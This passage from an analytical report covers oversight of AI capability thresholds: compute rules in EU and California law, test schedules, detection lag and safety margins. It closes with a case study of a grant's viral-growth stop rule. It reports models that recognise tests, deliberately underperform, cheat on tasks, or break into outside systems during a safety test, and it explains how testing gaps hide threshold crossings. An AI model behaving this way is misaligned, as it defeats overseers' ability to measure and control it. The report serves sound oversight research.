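An overseer gets more warning when abilities improve smoothly with scale than when they appear suddenly. Average measures often improve smoothly. Maiwald and colleagues found that the effect of filtering grew with each increase in model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. They trained models of only five sizes, so they could have missed a jump between two of them.

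A smooth improvement can also look like a jump when a test counts only complete success. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each of which must work, and that a model's chance of completing any one step rises steadily by two percentage points a month, starting at 70%. Its chance of completing the whole attack is the single-step chance raised to the tenth power:

| Month | Chance per step | Chance of completing all ten |
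|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 3% |
| 5 | 80% | 11% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 12 | 94% | 54% |

An overseer who watches only the last column sees little change for five months and then a rapid rise. Scoring each step can reveal the trend from the start. In an extreme case, the network attacks in the gpt-oss study, every model scored zero without hints, so the test could not show which was closer to succeeding.

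Some jumps in measured capability happen without any increase in scale. The gpt-oss score rose from zero to better than experts mainly because the model stopped refusing, and it probably had much of the knowledge already. An overseer who tests only the version that refuses may conclude that a dangerous ability is months away when a single fine-tuning run could unlock it.

Even when ability rises smoothly with compute, an overseer gets little warning if a project adds the compute quickly. Fine-tuning the largest protein model took 12 to 20 hours of one chip's time, so the lost ability could return between two weekly meetings. If a developer moves straight to a tenfold larger run, the overseer has only one measurement before it and one after. Forecasts from smaller runs can help if the later model has the same tools and similar fine-tuning.

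Reviewers can miss gradual growth in capability if they compare each model only with the one before. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach High or beyond without any clear step. If a project needs re-review only when a score rises by more than five points, ten updates of four points each would add 40 points without triggering a re-review. Setting a fixed limit, or comparing each model with the one originally admitted, would avoid this.

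### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out who is responsible under EU law for a model after another company changes it. If the company that trained the model makes the changes itself, they count as part of the same model, whose life begins with the large pre-training run. The company must track the compute used throughout the model's life and notify the regulator if the running total reaches 10^25 FLOP.

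Another company that modifies the model becomes legally responsible as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company must notify the regulator. If a different company did the same reinforcement learning on the original model, it would normally not have to notify, even though the resulting model could be identical. The extra training uses only a sixth of the original compute, and meeting the one-third criterion would take more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

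The result changes again if the second company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. If the original model is not classed as posing systemic risk, the limit falls to a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The same extra training is now 45 times over the limit, so the company becomes a provider and must document its changes. If the original model does pose systemic risk, the substitute limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

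The guidelines use a relative limit because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. That is a fair reason to use a percentage, but it doesn't justify choosing 33%. Restoring the protein models' lost ability took at most 0.42% of the original compute, roughly an eightieth of the EU limit. The criterion also applies to each modification separately, so two companies could each add 30% without either becoming a provider.

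The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most developers can build on existing models without heavy regulation. The guidelines are not binding, and a smaller modification that clearly made a model more dangerous could still count as significant.

### Adding later training to the total

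California's SB 53 sets a cumulative threshold of 10^26 operations, which counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If the original run took 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuning at the typical 1% of that would bring the total to 9.09 × 10^25, below the threshold. At 14%, the highest typical share that Heim and Koessler found, the total would be 1.03 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model.

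Twelve rounds of fine-tuning, each using 1% of the original compute, would also take this model over the threshold. The project would change category after the twelfth round, even if the first round had added the dangerous ability. A single 1% round can take a model over the threshold only if the model has already used more than 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

According to Wei and colleagues, SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would instead have treated models fine-tuned with less than a specified amount of compute as derivatives of the original and put them under the same rules. Those models would have stayed under oversight as long as the original was covered.

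### What the counts leave out

Both ways of counting compute largely ignore tools and inference. The EU guidelines also let a developer leave out the compute used to train a larger model that it distils into a smaller one, and the compute used to generate publicly available training data. They do count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away. A provider's estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, so the error allowed on the original training compute can be 30 times the compute used in a typical round of fine-tuning.

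Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute total. They argue that the established relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that regulators could not practically remeasure it every time someone modified a model. These are good reasons not to expect much from a more detailed count. But if a change that adds 1% to the total can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in compute, a low total is weak evidence that a modified model is still low-risk.

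The best defence of the simple count is that it can identify the original models whose developers should test for later changes. A company with a large model can estimate in advance what others might add, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and regulators need not track thousands of small modifications. The one-third rule partly reflects this idea. The guidelines say that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications would affect systemic risk, which implies that it should consider smaller ones. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* makes a related point about American negligence law, in which liability depends partly on whether a harm was foreseeable. Measuring how far a model can improve on a small budget shows which harmful modifications its developer should have expected.

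This defence does not cover models that start below the threshold, such as the protein models and many of the small models that research projects modify. For these projects, an overseer could use three other triggers that are nearly as easy to check as compute: new training data on a hazardous subject, access to a new tool, or a higher spending limit per task. All appear in ordinary project records, but none measures how dangerous the model has become.

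## Detecting a threshold crossing: tests, intervals and safety margins

Overseers can learn how dangerous a model has become only by testing it. A thorough test takes weeks and a lot of computing, so they test at intervals, and a model can cross a threshold between two tests. The detection lag is the time between the model crossing the threshold and the overseers finding out.

### What sets off a new test

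The first company policies scheduled tests by growth in compute, and some also by elapsed time. In December 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. From October 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

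Tests triggered by a multiple of effective compute become more frequent as progress speeds up. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a fourfold increase takes about six months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, it takes about four months. A fixed six-month interval does not adjust this way, but unlike a compute multiple, it covers gains from better tools and longer inference.

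Anthropic originally set its calendar interval at three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. It moved to six months because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Since a weak test can miss a crossing even when it is on time, the change is reasonable if the longer interval produces better tests.

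Fixed multiples have since become less common. Google DeepMind dropped its own in February 2025 and now relies on early-warning tests, which it can run more often if progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts as posing such risks. Because the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, they don't limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

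Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to run light tests on models with systemic risk at trigger points they define themselves, which can be based on time, training compute, inference compute or new tools. They must redo the full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, which could arise from further training, a material change in use or a serious incident. They also send the regulator an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code therefore covers changes in tools and inference that compute thresholds miss, although each company decides how large a change must be to trigger a test.

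| Trigger | Example from a published policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiple | Anthropic, 2024: fourfold effective compute | Barely registers tools or inference |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic, 2026: a report every three to six months | Takes no account of how fast models improve |
| Capability result | Anthropic, 2024: a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities | Someone must already have run a test |
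| Incident | EU Code: a serious incident | Comes after the harm, or nearly |
| Planned change of use | Anthropic, 2026: large-scale autonomous research | Misses growth while the use stays the same |

Triggers based on capability results can be very specific, like the tenfold limit on viral growth in one US research grant. A planned change of use is probably the easiest trigger to enforce, because the developer decides on the change and so knows about it beforehand.

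### A simulation of detection lag

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that a model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

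*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) used METR's data to simulate how a shortage of money delays detection. The simulation uses two trends. The first is METR's early-2025 finding that time horizons double about every seven months. Bova used it to predict, for every third month from 2025 to 2030, a model's chance of success at tasks of each length. That chance falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer, and the curve shifts towards longer tasks as models improve. The second trend is that the cost of running a model on a task roughly doubles when the task takes a human twice as long.

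Bova then defined an adequate test as one that runs from tasks the model passes 90% of the time to tasks it passes only 10% of the time. The harder tasks account for most of the cost, and the simulated evaluators drop the hardest ones first if they are short of money. For example, if an adequate test covers tasks of one to 64 hours, then by Bova's cost formula half the full test's budget pays for tasks of up to about 32 hours, but a tenth pays only for tasks of up to about seven hours.

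The simulation draws tasks from this shortened range, has an imaginary model attempt them and converts the results into an estimate of ability. It then checks whether the estimate exceeds a threshold set at tasks that take a human 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. This is repeated many times, and the detection lag is the median extra time before the estimate crosses the threshold, excluding runs in which it never does.

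The result depended heavily on the scoring method. METR fits a curve to the passes and failures and estimates the task length at which success would be 50%, even if the test contains no task that long. This method's detection rate jumped at the right moment, even on a small budget. The more common method, which adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight, worked well only with close to the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late and was increasingly likely to miss it entirely.

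A threshold crossing can stay hidden permanently if the evaluator lacks the resources to run the whole test. Suppose a test has five levels, worth one to five points in order of difficulty, and the threshold is 10 points out of 15. If the evaluator can't run the two hardest levels, a model that solves the other three scores six, even if it could have solved all five.

The simulation probably makes METR's method look better than it is, because the simulated model's success follows exactly the kind of curve that the method assumes. Bova also gave every curve the same slope, although real slopes vary considerably. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. An evaluator who extrapolates from short tasks to 12-day ones could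 therefore be badly wrong. The warning about weighted scores is more reliable, because it holds whatever the shape of the curve.

### How far a model can overshoot

Even a perfect test leaves a lag if the overseer runs it only now and then. Suppose a measured ability doubles every d months, tests come every T months, and each test takes L months to produce a result. In the worst case the model falls just short of the threshold at one test. It then improves for T months until the next test and for another L months until the result arrives. By that time its ability is

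2^((T + L)/d)

times the threshold.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. Six months between tests (T = 6) and one month before the overseer hears the result (L = 1) are roughly the outer limits of Anthropic's reporting schedule, though the company may well test more often than it reports. With these values, the time horizon of a model that crosses the threshold just after a test could grow by a factor of 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.85, before the overseer hears of the crossing. If the threshold is 40 hours, the model might have reached 154 hours by then. If the crossing comes midway between two tests, the factor is about 2.2.

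| Tests every | Results take | Worst overshoot if ability doubles every 7 months | Worst overshoot if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 2.0× | 3.85× |
| 6 months | 2 weeks | 1.9× | 3.5× |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 3 months | 2 weeks | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1.2× | 1.3× |

Testing twice as often helps much more than getting results faster, and there is a limit to how fast results can come. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should in theory take about a day, but staff must also set up access, repair broken tasks and check for cheating, so the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

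METR's 3.6-month figure describes a trend across public models from several developers, not the progress of any one project. A single model may not improve for months and then improve a great deal in one week of fine-tuning, in which case no smooth formula applies. An overseer should use the project's own test history once it exists, and METR's figure as a stand-in until then.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon trend seems to be better established than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the worst overshoot between 3.4 and 4.5. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a problem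 for detecting a crossing because a threshold is set at a particular horizon.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. By his calculation, at 80% reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those that models handled inside OpenAI, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. If he is right, an overseer who cares about messy real-world tasks can assume slower growth, unless the threshold is itself a benchmark score.

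### Safety margins and false alarms

An overseer who wants warning before a crossing can set an alert at the threshold divided by the worst overshoot factor. With a factor of 3.85, a 40-hour threshold needs an alert at about 10 hours. Google DeepMind uses alert levels for the same reason, to show when a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes another kind of margin. Before GPT-5's release, METR assessed whether near-future models would pose a catastrophic risk, in addition to assessing GPT-5 itself.

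The drawback is that the project may have to act early. If ability grows as expected, the overseer learns of the alert up to six months before the crossing, and three months before on average. If ability doubles every seven months instead, the alert comes about seven to 13 months before the crossing, and the project may spend all that time under safeguards it does not yet need. If progress stalls before the threshold, the alert is a false alarm.

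Measurement error makes the margin larger still. In January, METR (2026) reported that, with an expanded set of tasks, the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times. Allowing for both the overshoot and an error of that size means dividing the threshold by almost nine, which puts the alert for a 40-hour threshold at about four and a half hours. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Opus 4.5 could already manage tasks of about five hours. Every leading model since then would have set off the alert, so it would no longer help anyone choose which models to examine.

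Anthropic's original policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold safety buffer. A year later the company conceded that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, and it replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement for informal estimates. The EU Code also calls for a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for weaknesses in the tests, but does not specify its size.

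A wide safety margin is easier to accept when an alert triggers only a modest response. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for autonomous abilities called for further tests of any model that reached it and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but did not yet require the company to apply them. A false alarm then leads to a few weeks of testing instead of months of restrictions.

### Shown to be crossed, or not ruled out

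Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a policy needs to set a burden of proof. The overseer can act either once a test shows that the model has crossed the threshold or as soon as the tests can no longer rule it out.

Whether an overseer waits for proof of a crossing or acts when one can't be ruled out can matter more than the testing schedule. Cotra reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours and the interval keeps the same proportions as models improve. An overseer who waits for proof acts when the lower end of the interval reaches 40 hours, at a central estimate of about 91 hours. One who acts when a crossing can't be ruled out does so when the upper end reaches 40 hours, at a central estimate of about seven hours. If the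 time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the second overseer would act 13 months before the first.

Anthropic moved towards the stricter standard in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Companies usually made that case by showing what the model could not do. In his talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director (Painter, 2025) explains that this requires evaluators to give a model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, not just run some tests and report the scores. He already expected the argument to become difficult, because on research tasks meant to take a full working day, models did roughly as well as human experts did in their first two hours.

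By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but described the assessment as more subjective than it would like. It supplemented that judgement with a report on the risk of sabotage, which it had promised to write for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI later had its own "cannot rule out" finding for its Astra model.

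Open Philanthropy wanted better tests for the opposite purpose, so that a high score would be convincing evidence of serious danger. Without such tests, an overseer who waits for proof may not act until after an incident. But acting on every doubt becomes very burdensome once tests can no longer rule out serious danger for any leading model. A sensible compromise is to respond to doubt with easy, reversible measures, such as more testing and tighter access, and to require stronger evidence for a long halt. If the harm would be irreversible, doubt should be enough to justify the long halt too, at least until better tests are ready.

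### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research. A company crosses it, for instance, if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

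In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that it already had. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation, which found that progress at Anthropic over the year to October had been about twice as fast as over the previous year. On 9 November Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true and reports that Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

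If the July models had crossed the threshold, the crossing went undetected for almost four months, even though Anthropic tests its own models and had let in an outside evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the models had crossed. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

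The definition also changed during the year. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant double the rate of progress, not double the productivity of researchers. The difference is large. Assuming that labour and computing matter about equally in experiments, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work roughly four to nine times as fast. In July Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic's explanation, that the threshold had proved difficult to put into practice, is believable. But an overseer who can redefine a threshold while a project approaches it needs somebody else to check the changes.

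### Cost, saturation and models that recognise tests

Harder tests take more work and money to build as well as to run. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of skilled work. Evaluators often estimate human completion times instead, and in January METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

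Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, often through a shared connection with strict usage limits. Developers grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. METR sometimes skips a release, so an overseer who relies on published results will have gaps.

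A test is saturated when leading models solve nearly all of it. It can then show that a model is above some level but not how far above. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November it had harder tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. A safety margin reduces the problem of saturation a little, because the test only has to be accurate at the alert level, which is below the threshold. If the alert level is lower by a factor of 3.85, tasks that give reliable readings up to 16 hours can be used for a threshold of about 60 hours.

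Models that recognise tests are harder to evaluate, because they may behave differently when they think someone is watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR looked for the problem in GPT-5 by having another AI review the model's reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but found many cases of cheating. Such a review works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

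The earlier formula gives the delay caused by a misleading score. If a model's real ability is k times what the test shows, detection comes d × log2(k) months later. At METR's current doubling time, a test that shows half the model's ability delays detection by 3.6 months, as much as lengthening the test interval from six months to almost ten. The delay is the same whether the model deliberately underperforms or the evaluator fails to draw out its best work.

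Some evaluators want outside testing to happen during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, long before the public can use it. Earlier tests would shorten the delay between a model crossing a threshold and anyone detecting it, but they need a secure environment, because OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

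## A stop rule written into a grant: EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold growth limit

A numeric limit protects people only if someone measures against it and reports the result. US officials set such a limit for a study of bat coronaviruses, and the parties still disagree about whether the project exceeded it.

In May 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds research on infections, awarded a five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, led the project, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did laboratory work as a subcontractor. From 2016 the grant required EcoHealth to stop its experiments with any altered virus that grew more than ten times as much as the original, and to send NIAID the data. NIH later concluded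 that one experiment had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly, but EcoHealth denied both.

### Why NIAID let the work continue

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIAID first questioned EcoHealth's grant in May 2016, 15 days after EcoHealth submitted its second annual progress report. After reading the report, NIAID (2016) wrote that the grant "may include" research covered by the pause and withheld the next year's money. It asked EcoHealth to determine within 15 days whether the pause applied and to explain its answer in detail. If the pause did apply, EcoHealth could redesign the experiments or drop them.

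EcoHealth replied that the altered viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous. It also offered to stop at once, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next if any of them grew faster than set benchmarks or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. In July NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply and let the work continue, with a limit on growth of "1 log", or a factor of ten, above the original virus. The *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, later quoted this condition. It covers only growth compared with the original virus, so NIAID had dropped the trigger EcoHealth offered for human airway cells.

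Rutgers professor Richard Ebright complained that NIH had in effect let EcoHealth decide whether its own research fell under the pause (Kerr, 2021). An NIH spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that EcoHealth did not write its own oversight terms, and that NIH had used similar one-log (tenfold) language on other MERS and SARS projects in 2015 and 2016.

Both have a point. NIAID asked for EcoHealth's own verdict and then agreed with it, but it also held back the money, put the question on the agenda of an internal review meeting and went back to the original application. It was reasonable to ask EcoHealth, which knew the planned experiments best. The handling was weaker after December 2017, when a system of departmental review replaced the pause. Under NIAID's procedure, staff were supposed to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding which projects needed a closer look, yet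 NIH never sent this one to the department, reasoning that nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people.

### Four award notices, two versions of the rule

NIAID renewed the grant each year through a document called a notice of award. The wording of the condition changed between notices, and two of them left it out.

| Notice | Growth compared with | What EcoHealth had to do above the limit |
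|---|---|---|
| 2016 (year 3) | The "parental backbone strain" | Stop experiments with the virus; send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| May 2017 (year 4) | No condition in the notice | Nothing stated |
| June 2018 (year 5) | "Wild type strains" | Notify NIAID immediately; further work might need departmental review |
| July 2019 (renewal) | No condition in the notice | Nothing stated |

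According to HHS, NIAID accidentally left the condition out of the 2017 notice, and the limit still applied that year. Someone at EcoHealth who checked only that notice would not have found the limit. In 2019, NIAID left the condition out deliberately because the renewed project would study more distantly related viruses.

The 2018 version was weaker. EcoHealth no longer had to stop, and the Wuhan committee no longer had to be told the result. The comparison also became less clear because "wild type" replaced "parental backbone". The parental backbone is the particular virus that the scientists altered, but "wild type" could mean either that virus or a natural strain known to be dangerous. In its 2016 letter, NIAID had used "wild type" for the SARS and MERS viruses themselves.

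### The missing fifth-year report

The fifth year of the grant ended in May 2019, and EcoHealth's report on it was due by the end of September. In an audit titled *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), the HHS Office of Inspector General found that EcoHealth had started the report in NIH's online system in July 2019 but had not submitted it. Department policy gave NIH 30 days after the deadline to follow up, but NIH first asked for the report on 23 July 2021, almost 22 months after the deadline, in a letter from Lauer (2021), its deputy director for outside research. EcoHealth submitted it 11 days later.

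EcoHealth told the auditors that the system had locked it out once NIH renewed the grant, and that NIH staff had not answered its questions or returned its calls. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth had contacted NIH about the report in July 2019, but found no sign that it had mentioned access problems. HHS later cited login records showing that the project's leader had reopened the draft in May 2020 to add a document and enter data. EcoHealth's explanation looks weak because the only locked password in those records dates from July 2021.

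NIH's long silence is no easier to excuse, because NIAID was able to pursue paperwork promptly. *Gain of Function Communications Between EcoHealth Alliance and NIAID*, a set of emails released to White Coat Waste Project, which campaigns against animal experiments, includes a NIAID official's request on 17 July 2019 for a current document on EcoHealth's overhead rate. The official asked for it by the next day and received it within four hours.

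In October 2021 NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, wrote to Congress about the late report. He disclosed that mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus had become sicker than mice infected with the original (NIH, 2021). Tabak called this an unexpected result that the researchers had not set out to produce. He also wrote that EcoHealth "failed to report this finding right away".

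None of this settles the origin of COVID-19. A late report about an unrelated virus is not evidence of a leak, and Tabak wrote that the viruses studied under the grant were too genetically distant from SARS-CoV-2, which causes the disease, to have become it. But his comparison covers only those viruses, so it cannot show what else the Wuhan institute held or whether the pandemic began in nature.

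### Did the virus grow too much?

NIH concluded from the fifth-year report that growth had exceeded the limit. In 2024, HHS wrote only that the experiment had "possibly" increased "viral activity" by more than one log. The auditors did not assess the science.

EcoHealth defended itself in comments printed with the audit. It argued that virologists normally measure growth by the amount of infectious virus, whereas this experiment counted copies of the viral genome, which also come from dead and incomplete viruses. It added that the altered virus was ahead only early in the experiment, with no meaningful difference by the end, and that the laboratory had used few mice and never repeated the work.

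The point about genome copies is fair, but EcoHealth had itself blurred the distinction between genome copies and infectious virus. In a letter asking for the original records, NIH (2022) quotes the fifth-year report as describing "an increasing viral titer", the standard term for the amount of infectious virus. EcoHealth later told the auditors that nobody had measured titers in either year. The phrase may have been careless, but a NIAID official who read it would have had good reason to think the limit applied.

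The result depends on when growth is measured as much as on the unit. Suppose that early on, the altered virus has produced 20 million genome copies and the original one million, and that by the end each has produced 100 million. The altered virus is over the limit early on, when the ratio is 20 (1.3 logs), but not at the end, when the ratio is 1 (zero logs). The condition named neither a time nor a unit, so two people could read the same data honestly and disagree about whether the virus had exceeded the limit.

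Viral growth is also only an indirect measure of danger. Tabak's letter to Congress described sicker mice and gave no growth figure. A separate stop rule based on worse illness might have suited the experiment better, although EcoHealth doubted that the survival and weight-loss data meant much with so few animals. Members of Congress complained in their *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022) that EcoHealth's 2016 proposal had not specified how it would evaluate the viruses' ability to cause disease. Kim (2021), in *What's going on with EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH and coronavirus research?*, found outside scientists split over whether the experiment was high-risk gain-of-function research that warranted extra federal review.

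The published evidence cannot show whether the virus crossed the limit, in large part because the unit was vague. That vagueness is a poor excuse for failing to raise the matter separately. EcoHealth described the early genome counts as "unexpected" in its own comments, and it could have asked NIAID whether they counted as growth. If the condition had required notice whenever a crossing could not be ruled out, EcoHealth would have had to notify NIAID regardless of which unit was right.

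### Did EcoHealth report it?

EcoHealth responded that it had reported the experiment before the fifth year began. It said the disputed figure came from the same experiment as a figure in its fourth-year report, which it emailed to NIH on 25 April 2018 with a request for a call. The call took place that July. EcoHealth said NIH raised no concern about the results until well after April 2020.

NIH's position on whether the two reports described the same experiment has varied. According to HHS, NIH's experts thought it more likely than not that the experiments were different, but NIH told the auditors that it could not determine this.

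Which version of the rule applied depends on when the experiment took place. If EcoHealth is right, the work took place before the June 2018 notice, so the 2016 condition governed it. EcoHealth should then have stopped using any virus that exceeded the limit, but the condition set no deadline for sending the data. If NIH is right, EcoHealth could have continued, but it had to notify NIAID immediately. EcoHealth told the auditors that its award notice did not contain the phrase "immediately notify". That is true of the 2016 condition as HHS quotes it, but the 2018 notice required EcoHealth to notify its NIAID contacts "immediately", so the defence fails if the experiment took place in year five.

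The auditors agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in a progress report is not immediate notification. They also found that NIH had never explained what process or timetable it expected, and NIH promised to define both. (The July 2026 US policy allows 24 hours.)

Self-reporting required EcoHealth to recognise, in its own subcontractor's data, a result that could interrupt its own project, and EcoHealth had an obvious interest in reading the condition narrowly. But if its account of the fourth-year report is true, it did not hide the data. The HHS Office of Inspector General attributed the lack of a separate notice to EcoHealth's belief that annual reports were enough. Self-reporting can fail in this way without anyone being dishonest. A funder can reduce the risk by asking for the measurements and making the comparison itself.

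The published documents may also be incomplete. *Scientist Behind Wuhan Bat Research Thanked Fauci Aide for Helping Shut Down* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that David Morens, a former NIAID adviser who exchanged emails with Daszak, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to hiding federal records from public-records requests.

### Annual reports as a check on experiments

In a reply to Congress, HHS (2022) said that NIH had overseen the grant mainly through four annual progress reports, the renewal application and published articles. NIH and EcoHealth staff also spoke and exchanged emails. All of these sources depended on what the researchers chose to describe, and no routine report was due when an experiment ended.

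Even if the fifth-year report had arrived on time, at the end of September 2019, the experiments it covered would already have been between four and 16 months old. When it did arrive, they were between 26 and 38 months old. NIAID had also renewed the grant for five more years two months before the last report on the first five was due.

Annual reports had worked in 2016, when NIAID's staff read one and held back money 15 days later, because the staff were reviewing planned work that they could still change. A stop rule applies to a result that already exists, and the work may be finished by the time an annual report arrives.

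More frequent reports would not have helped if nobody compared them with the limit. If EcoHealth's account is right, NIH had the figures from April 2018 and did not object for three and a half years. On that account, NIAID needed someone whose job included checking each report against the grant's special conditions.

### A laboratory in Wuhan

Little in the audit suggests that distance caused the failure to give notice. EcoHealth staff met Wuhan scientists at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and travelled to the city at least once a year. EcoHealth already had the results in New York when it wrote its reports. It was responsible for the late report, and NIH failed to ask for it.

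NIH later had trouble checking EcoHealth's account because the Wuhan institute held the laboratory records. In April 2020, NIH told EcoHealth to stop sending money to the institute. In November 2021, it asked EcoHealth for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files, which might have shown whether the two reports described the same experiment. EcoHealth had no copies, so it forwarded the request to Wuhan, but received nothing. EcoHealth argued that NIH had waited 18 months after cutting off the institute to ask for the records, and that political tension had shut down communication between the scientists during that time.

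Under US grant rules, NIH has no direct relationship with a subcontractor, so it had to rely on EcoHealth's contract with the institute. In August 2022, NIH found that the contract lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. The Inspector General's staff, however, thought EcoHealth's contracts did allow it to examine such records. The disagreement probably mattered little in practice, because a New York charity could hardly have forced a Chinese government laboratory to hand over notebooks in 2021. EcoHealth could have collected copies much more easily as each experiment finished, while the two sides were still meeting regularly.

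### What the sanctions punished

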